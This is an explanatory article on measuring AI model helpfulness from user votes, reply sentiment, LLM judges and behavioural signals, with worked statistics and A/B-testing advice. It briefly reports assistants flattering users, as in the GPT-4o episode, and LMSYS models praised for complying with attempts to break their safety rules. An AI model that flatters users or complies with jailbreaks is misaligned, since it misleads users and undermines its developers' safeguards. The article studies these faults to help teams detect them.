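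A reward model doesn't have to have all the faults of raw votes. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, sampled 32 responses to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of distorting responses. That is better than favoring them, as votes might, but a company that wants fewer such responses would need to train against them explicitly.

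### What votes get right

While explaining what had gone wrong, OpenAI still called votes "often useful" and said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible, since users have little reason to vote down an answer that helped them. But how often a thumbs-down means this depends on how good the assistant is.

If everyone votes, with *u* = 95% and *w* = 40%, the mediocre assistant from the start of this section gets 30,000 thumbs down on unhelpful responses and 2,500 on helpful ones, so 92% of its thumbs down are for unhelpful responses. The excellent assistant gets 6,000 and 4,500, so only 57% are. As an assistant improves, a larger share of its thumbs down will reflect voters' mistakes or tastes.

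Even if just 57% of thumbs-down responses are failures, the votes are very useful to a team looking for faults. Across all the excellent assistant's responses, 10% are failures, so a team reading at random would have to read almost six times as many to find the same number. But a team that read only thumbs-down responses might fix only the failures that users notice, and it would never find the 4,000 unhelpful responses that received a thumbs-up.

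Votes are also better than expert ratings for some purposes, because users know what they wanted. An expert can check whether a summary is accurate, but only the user knows that it had to fit on one slide or make sense to a ten-year-old. The Microsoft experiment does not refute this, because its graders judged the essays' quality without knowing how much each writer valued the extra 12 minutes.

What people like also matters because, as Kewenig and colleagues point out, people will probably decline an optional tool that feels less helpful. An assistant can't improve the work of people who have stopped using it. Participants in their study were often unwilling to make the effort. On the second document, 119 of the 297 pasted much of the assignment's wording into the chat instead of writing their own instructions. A team that believes in a demanding feature should try to make its benefits visible,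 for example by showing users one draft from before they planned and one from after.

Data from Meta's assistant support the link between votes and continued use. Han and colleagues found that when a new user's share of thumbs-up feedback on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-down feedback was associated with 7% lower odds. The associations are modest, and people who were already enthusiastic may have both voted up and stayed. Returning also doesn't prove that the assistant helped, because flattery may bring people back too.

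User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognized the GPT-4o problem two days after the release. A small A/B test had not revealed the fault, but a much larger group of people using the model for their own purposes helped expose it. Teams should keep reading complaints after a launch even if the share of thumbs-up votes looks good.

### Which tasks votes suit

Votes measure helpfulness best when users can tell right away whether a response did what they needed, so how well they work can vary from task to task.

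| Task | What the user can judge when voting | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email, suggesting names, making a picture | Nearly everything that matters | Good |
| Summarizing a document the user knows well | Accuracy, length and emphasis | Good |
| Writing code or a spreadsheet formula | Very little until they run it | Good only after a trial |
| Stating facts the user can't check, or translating into a language they don't read | Clarity and tone | Poor for accuracy |
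| Advising on health, money or relationships | Whether the advice is clear and welcome | Poor, and may reward flattery |
| Teaching | How easy the lesson felt | Poor, and may favor the weaker lesson |
| Making a booking or changing files out of the user's sight | What the assistant reports | Poor until the user sees the result |
| Refusing a harmful request | That they did not get what they wanted | Misleading |

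Whether a user can judge an answer depends on the user as well as the task. An accountant can spot a mistake in an answer about tax, while someone filing a return for the first time probably can't. Teams rarely know how expert a user is, so they should be cautious about votes on subjects where many users are likely to be beginners.

A team can use this classification to report its approval share in two parts. Suppose that 240 of the 600 votes in the invented month are on tasks that users can judge at once. The approval share for those 240 votes would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is wider than the margin for all 600, but it would be much easier to interpret as a measure of helpfulness. Selection bias would still affect who votes. For code, the team could invite a vote after the user has had time to run it.

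On the remaining tasks, responses that get a thumbs down are still worth reading for faults, but the share of thumbs-up votes should not decide which version to release. If a new version gains approval mainly on advice and questions of fact, the team should have someone with the relevant knowledge read a sample of those responses, since more agreeable or more convincing answers would produce the same gain even if they were no more helpful.

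## Checking votes against other evidence

Users voted on only 0.6% of responses in the hypothetical month, but many wrote another message, copied the text, ran the code or came back the next day, all of which a team can observe. A language model can also grade any response. These sources cover far more responses than votes do, but each has its own biases.

### The tone of the next message

People who reply to an assistant often reveal what they thought of its last answer. Nam and colleagues used these replies to score answers without votes in the Cider Chat logs. They excluded the first message of every conversation, since no answer comes before it, which left about 83% of messages. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rated the tone of each remaining message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

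The model often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints. So for every message it had rated negative, the researchers used a model to separate the developer's own words from the computer's output, then rated the developer's words again on their own. They converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1, treated each as a score for the answer just before the message, and averaged the scores in each conversation.

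About 75% of all turns were rated neutral. The 8% rated positive or negative is still more than 13 times the share that received a vote. But the method can't score the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. In Cider Chat, these last answers were about one in six of the total, and they included answers that solved the problem or made the developer give up.

Only 32 answers had both a vote and a non-neutral score. The votes and scores agreed more often than chance would explain (*p* < 0.01), and the test result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. With so few answers, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.7.

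Two of the researchers also read 50 messages from each category and judged from the surrounding conversation whether the developer was satisfied. Their labels matched the automatic ones for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones, or 75% overall. If a quarter of all messages labelled neutral contain a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the method misses a signal in about 19% of turns, more than twice the share in which it finds one.

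A developer's average sentiment over four weeks correlated weakly (0.15) with whether they used the assistant in the next four weeks. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

Users write complaints far more readily than praise, so the balance of positive and negative messages is a poor guide to the helpful share. At Cider's rates, the invented month would produce about 7,000 negative messages and 1,000 positive ones. The approval share would then be 12.5%, compared with 70% from the votes.

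Users expressed satisfaction more often than dissatisfaction in ChatGPT conversations, the reverse of the Cider result. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and university economists, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A classifier labeled each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown based on whether the user's next message showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Good labels were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions, so the difference from Cider may come from what the classifier counts as satisfaction as well as from the users.

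Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with votes. Both the classifier and users rated "Asking" messages, in which people seek information or advice, more highly. This agreement about kinds of requests is useful, but it does not show that a label and a vote would agree on the same response. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, OpenAI checked its classifiers on 149 public conversations, and the human raters barely agreed with one another about interaction quality. Their kappa was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nam and colleagues' two raters reached 0.72, perhaps because the model had already classified two-thirds of their messages as positive or negative.

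A model's estimate of users' satisfaction can be a better measure than their tone. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, had GPT-5.4 read 70,450 customer-support conversations from a fundraising site. Its estimates of customers' satisfaction correlated at 0.47 with the ratings customers left, compared with 0.36 for tone alone. Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations, for example when a customer quietly gave up. Potteiger works for an analytics firm and could check the estimates only against customers who chose to leave a rating. Still, it makes sense to ask the model whether users got what they needed instead of how they sounded.

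### Corrections and complaints in chat logs

Users can also give feedback without emotion, for example by asking an assistant to label the y-axis of a chart. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, examined such messages in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people test and compare models.

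The researchers read 109 conversations and labeled every user message after the first. Negative feedback could be a reworded request, a statement that the answer was wrong, a correction, or a request for missing information. More than half of the later messages in longer conversations contained feedback. This share is far above Cider's 8%, mainly because the definition of feedback is much broader. The definition also includes some messages from users who were happy with the answer and wanted more.

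The praise was sometimes misleading. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so they explain little of the negative feedback.

GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labeled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A current model would probably do better, but a team should still check the model's labels against human labels before using its counts.

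The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from the original request alone, and trained small models on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, the complaints raised one model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on a test of short questions but lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4 on a test of longer, more complex tasks. They concluded that the feedback is informative about users but noisy for training.

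Later results are more encouraging. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and used them to train a reward model that performed comparably to conventional ones. Their results may differ from earlier ones because of how they filtered and used the feedback. Random noise matters less for measurement because it partly averages out over thousands of messages, but a bias toward complaints does not.

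Many failures also lead to no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and many left abruptly.

The 79% overstates how often users choose to stay silent, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message and so had no later message in which the user could complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible, as expected when the user writes only once. A model labelled the failures, so some of the users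 who left may have had what they needed.

### Grading by a language model

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's responses. It can grade every response, including the last one in a conversation, and costs much less than human raters. However, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that LLM judges often don't detect the same faults as users.

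Researchers took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model insert four kinds of error into them, producing 2,000 faulty answers. One kind reversed cause and effect. Another removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every account. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve each answer, once with a simulated user comment explaining the fault and once without. They repeated the test with 1,000 examples of negative feedback from real conversations.

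Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge, compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the comment fixed the fault and the other did not.

| | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
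| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the other cases, the judge chose the answer that still had the fault or called a tie. It could detect the planted errors when nothing else differed, choosing the original answer over the faulty one at least 96% of the time. But revisions made without the comment changed the style more, and the judge favored such changes, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. Two versions of an assistant usually differ in both style and substance, so a judge comparing them could make the same mistake.

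The results for real feedback are less certain. A model also classified whether each revision had fixed the fault. Its labels agreed well with human labels for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly for real feedback (0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments.

A judge is also more likely to miss the faults of a similar model. As the judge, the larger model was right 88% of the time on faults it could fix without help, but only 72% on faults it could fix only with a comment. A company should therefore avoid relying on a model to grade itself and use a more capable judge if it has one.

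Even a perfect judge of quality would lack some of what the user knows. The researchers excluded about half of the real feedback because it did not apply to everyone asking the same question, as when someone requests a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Those cases matter when measuring helpfulness, but a judge that sees only the original request can't anticipate them.

Human raters have the same disadvantage. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through recipes and home repairs. Outside raters agreed with one another 80% of the time about whether a conversation was good, but with the users only 61% of the time, so agreement among raters does not prove that they know what users experienced.

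All this is a reason not to replace votes with automatic grades. Votes and users' comments contain information that the judge may not have. In one test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised its success rate from 49% to 60%.

A team can still use a judge if it measures the judge's errors. Suppose the judge approves of 92% of 10,000 randomly chosen responses, and users rate 400 of them. Of those 400, the judge approves of 364 (91%) and users approve of 344 (86%). The judge's approval rate is five points too high, so the team subtracts five points from 92% to get a corrected estimate of 87%.

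The judge's extra 9,600 grades may add little precision. If the judge and the users disagree on 48 of the 400 responses, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, the same as the estimate from the 400 user verdicts alone. This judge agrees with users 88% of the time, only slightly more than the 86% agreement of a judge that approved every response.

### What users do afterwards

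Behavior is available for users who never vote or complain, but most actions have more than one explanation.

| What the user does | What a team may conclude | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the text | The response was useful | The user wants to check it or show someone a mistake |
| Retries or rewords the request | The response failed | The user wants alternatives or has moved to the next step |
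| Accepts suggested code | The code works | The user has not run it or plans to rewrite it |
| Leaves the conversation | The problem is solved | The user gave up or believed a wrong answer |
| Returns the next day | The assistant is helpful | The problem remains, or using the assistant is a habit |
| Completes the task | The assistant helped | The user would have succeeded anyway |

A team could easily misread a new request as a complaint about the previous answer. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a user who searched for "Conference poster layout", spent 42.6 seconds on an AI-written summary, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The paper's model inferred that the user had adopted the suggested layout, and that the long viewing time meant the summary was too wordy. The user's feedback was consistent with this: they ticked "Too Verbose" but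 not "Not What I Wanted". This is one selected case, so it doesn't show how often the model is right.

In the study of recipes and repairs, no single behavior correlated strongly with users' ratings. People who completed their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5, but an easy task could raise both completion and satisfaction. An A/B test helps because it gives both versions of the assistant the same mix of tasks on average. If more users complete their tasks with one version, that version probably caused the difference.

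Nam and colleagues point out that acceptance rates work well for autocomplete, where a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, but poorly for chat, where people often use an answer without accepting anything. Whether people return takes time to observe and does not show what went wrong. Completion is measured over the whole conversation, and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes that such overall measures cannot identify which response satisfied or disappointed the user.

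A team can best check votes against outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For code, it can see whether the project's tests pass and whether the code is still there two weeks later. For a booking, it can see whether the reservation exists. These checks leave out most conversations, especially those about advice or ideas, and they require the user's permission to look beyond the chat.

### A procedure for combining the evidence

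A team can first use thumbs-down votes to find faults. One person can read all 180 downvoted responses from the invented month in a few days and group them by cause. Reading a few hundred complaints in users' next messages will reveal faults that voters missed. Neither source shows how common a fault is, so the team should look for each one in a random sample of responses. If a fault appears in 6 of 400 sampled responses, it probably affects between 700 and 3,200 of the month's 100,000.

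The team should also use the random sample to estimate the share of responses that are helpful, preferably by asking the users themselves and following up with those who don't reply. Experts can check facts that users can't verify, but the team should report those results separately because a response can be accurate without helping the user.

To estimate change, the team should run an A/B test and compare thumbs-up votes, thumbs-down votes and complaints, each per 1,000 responses. Counting complaints makes the test much more sensitive. At Cider's rate, detecting a fall in negative messages from 7% to 6.5% takes about 40,000 responses per version, while detecting a rise in the approval share from 70% to 72% takes about 1.3 million. A design effect would increase both numbers. The team should also track how many responses receive any reply, because a version that makes people leave sooner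 will get fewer complaints.

Finally, the team should use delayed outcomes to check whether the responses users approve of are the ones that help them. The invented month had 40,000 coding responses, with 240 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down. Suppose the code passed its tests for 85% of the thumbs-up responses and 30% of the thumbs-down ones. Votes on code would then be a good indicator of whether it works. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the gap would be within its ten-point margin of error, and the votes would mostly reflect something other than whether the code works.

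Outcomes can also show which users are more likely to vote. Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 coding responses passed and 10,000 failed. With the first pair of figures, 252 of the votes were on code that passed and 148 on code that failed. Users voted on 0.84% of the code that passed and 1.48% of the code that failed, so they were about 1.8 times as likely to vote after a failure. This ratio applies only to code, and it compares unhelpful responses with helpful ones only to the extent that passing the tests means the response helped.

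### When the sources disagree

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues studied an update made to an Amazon chatbot between February and March 2025. Users voted on about 3% of questions, and most votes were thumbs down. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict votes from six automatic grades, such as whether an answer kept to its sources, and applied it to questions with and without votes.

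For one topic, both the actual and the predicted votes became significantly worse. For all topics together, actual votes improved by an estimated 0.164, while predicted votes declined by an estimated 0.059. Both changes were statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues trust the predictions more because the predictions cover many more questions and, in their view, reduce the bias from who votes. But the model was trained on votes from the same volunteers, so, like reweighting, it can't adjust for unhappy users being more likely to vote. Its estimates may also be smaller because the grades predict votes poorly.

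The improvement in actual votes is doubtful too. It comes from a subsample of 134, and the approval share in the full counts fell slightly, from 17% to 15%. The number of questions also rose from 1,413 to 6,616, so the users in March may have differed from those in February. An A/B test would have separated the effect of the update from the change in users, and a random sample of user verdicts would have reduced the dependence on volunteers.

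When votes conflict with other evidence, a team should first check that both cover the same period and users, and that both measure either single responses or whole conversations, since a vote on one response need not match the outcome of the conversation. The team should then read some of the conversations where the two conflict, because the pattern often suggests a cause.

| Result of an A/B test | Likely explanation | What to do |
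|---|---|---|
| Approval rises, but verdicts from a random sample do not | Satisfied users have become more likely to vote | Disregard the rise in approval |
| Approval and user verdicts rise, but outcomes get worse | Responses are more convincing or flattering | Delay the release and have experts read a sample |
| Outcomes improve, but approval falls | The new version takes more effort to use | Keep the benefit and reduce the effort |
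| The LLM judge's grades rise, but user verdicts do not | The judge prefers the style or lacks the user's context | Check the facts separately and rely on users for the rest |
| Complaints fall, and so do replies | Users may be leaving instead of complaining | Ask a random sample of those who left |

The team should decide before the test which source to trust when sources conflict, because otherwise it may trust whichever one favors the release. For code and bookings, it should trust the outcome. For a birthday poem or the tone of an email, the user's judgement is the best evidence available. For medical facts, an expert's judgement should count for more than the user's.
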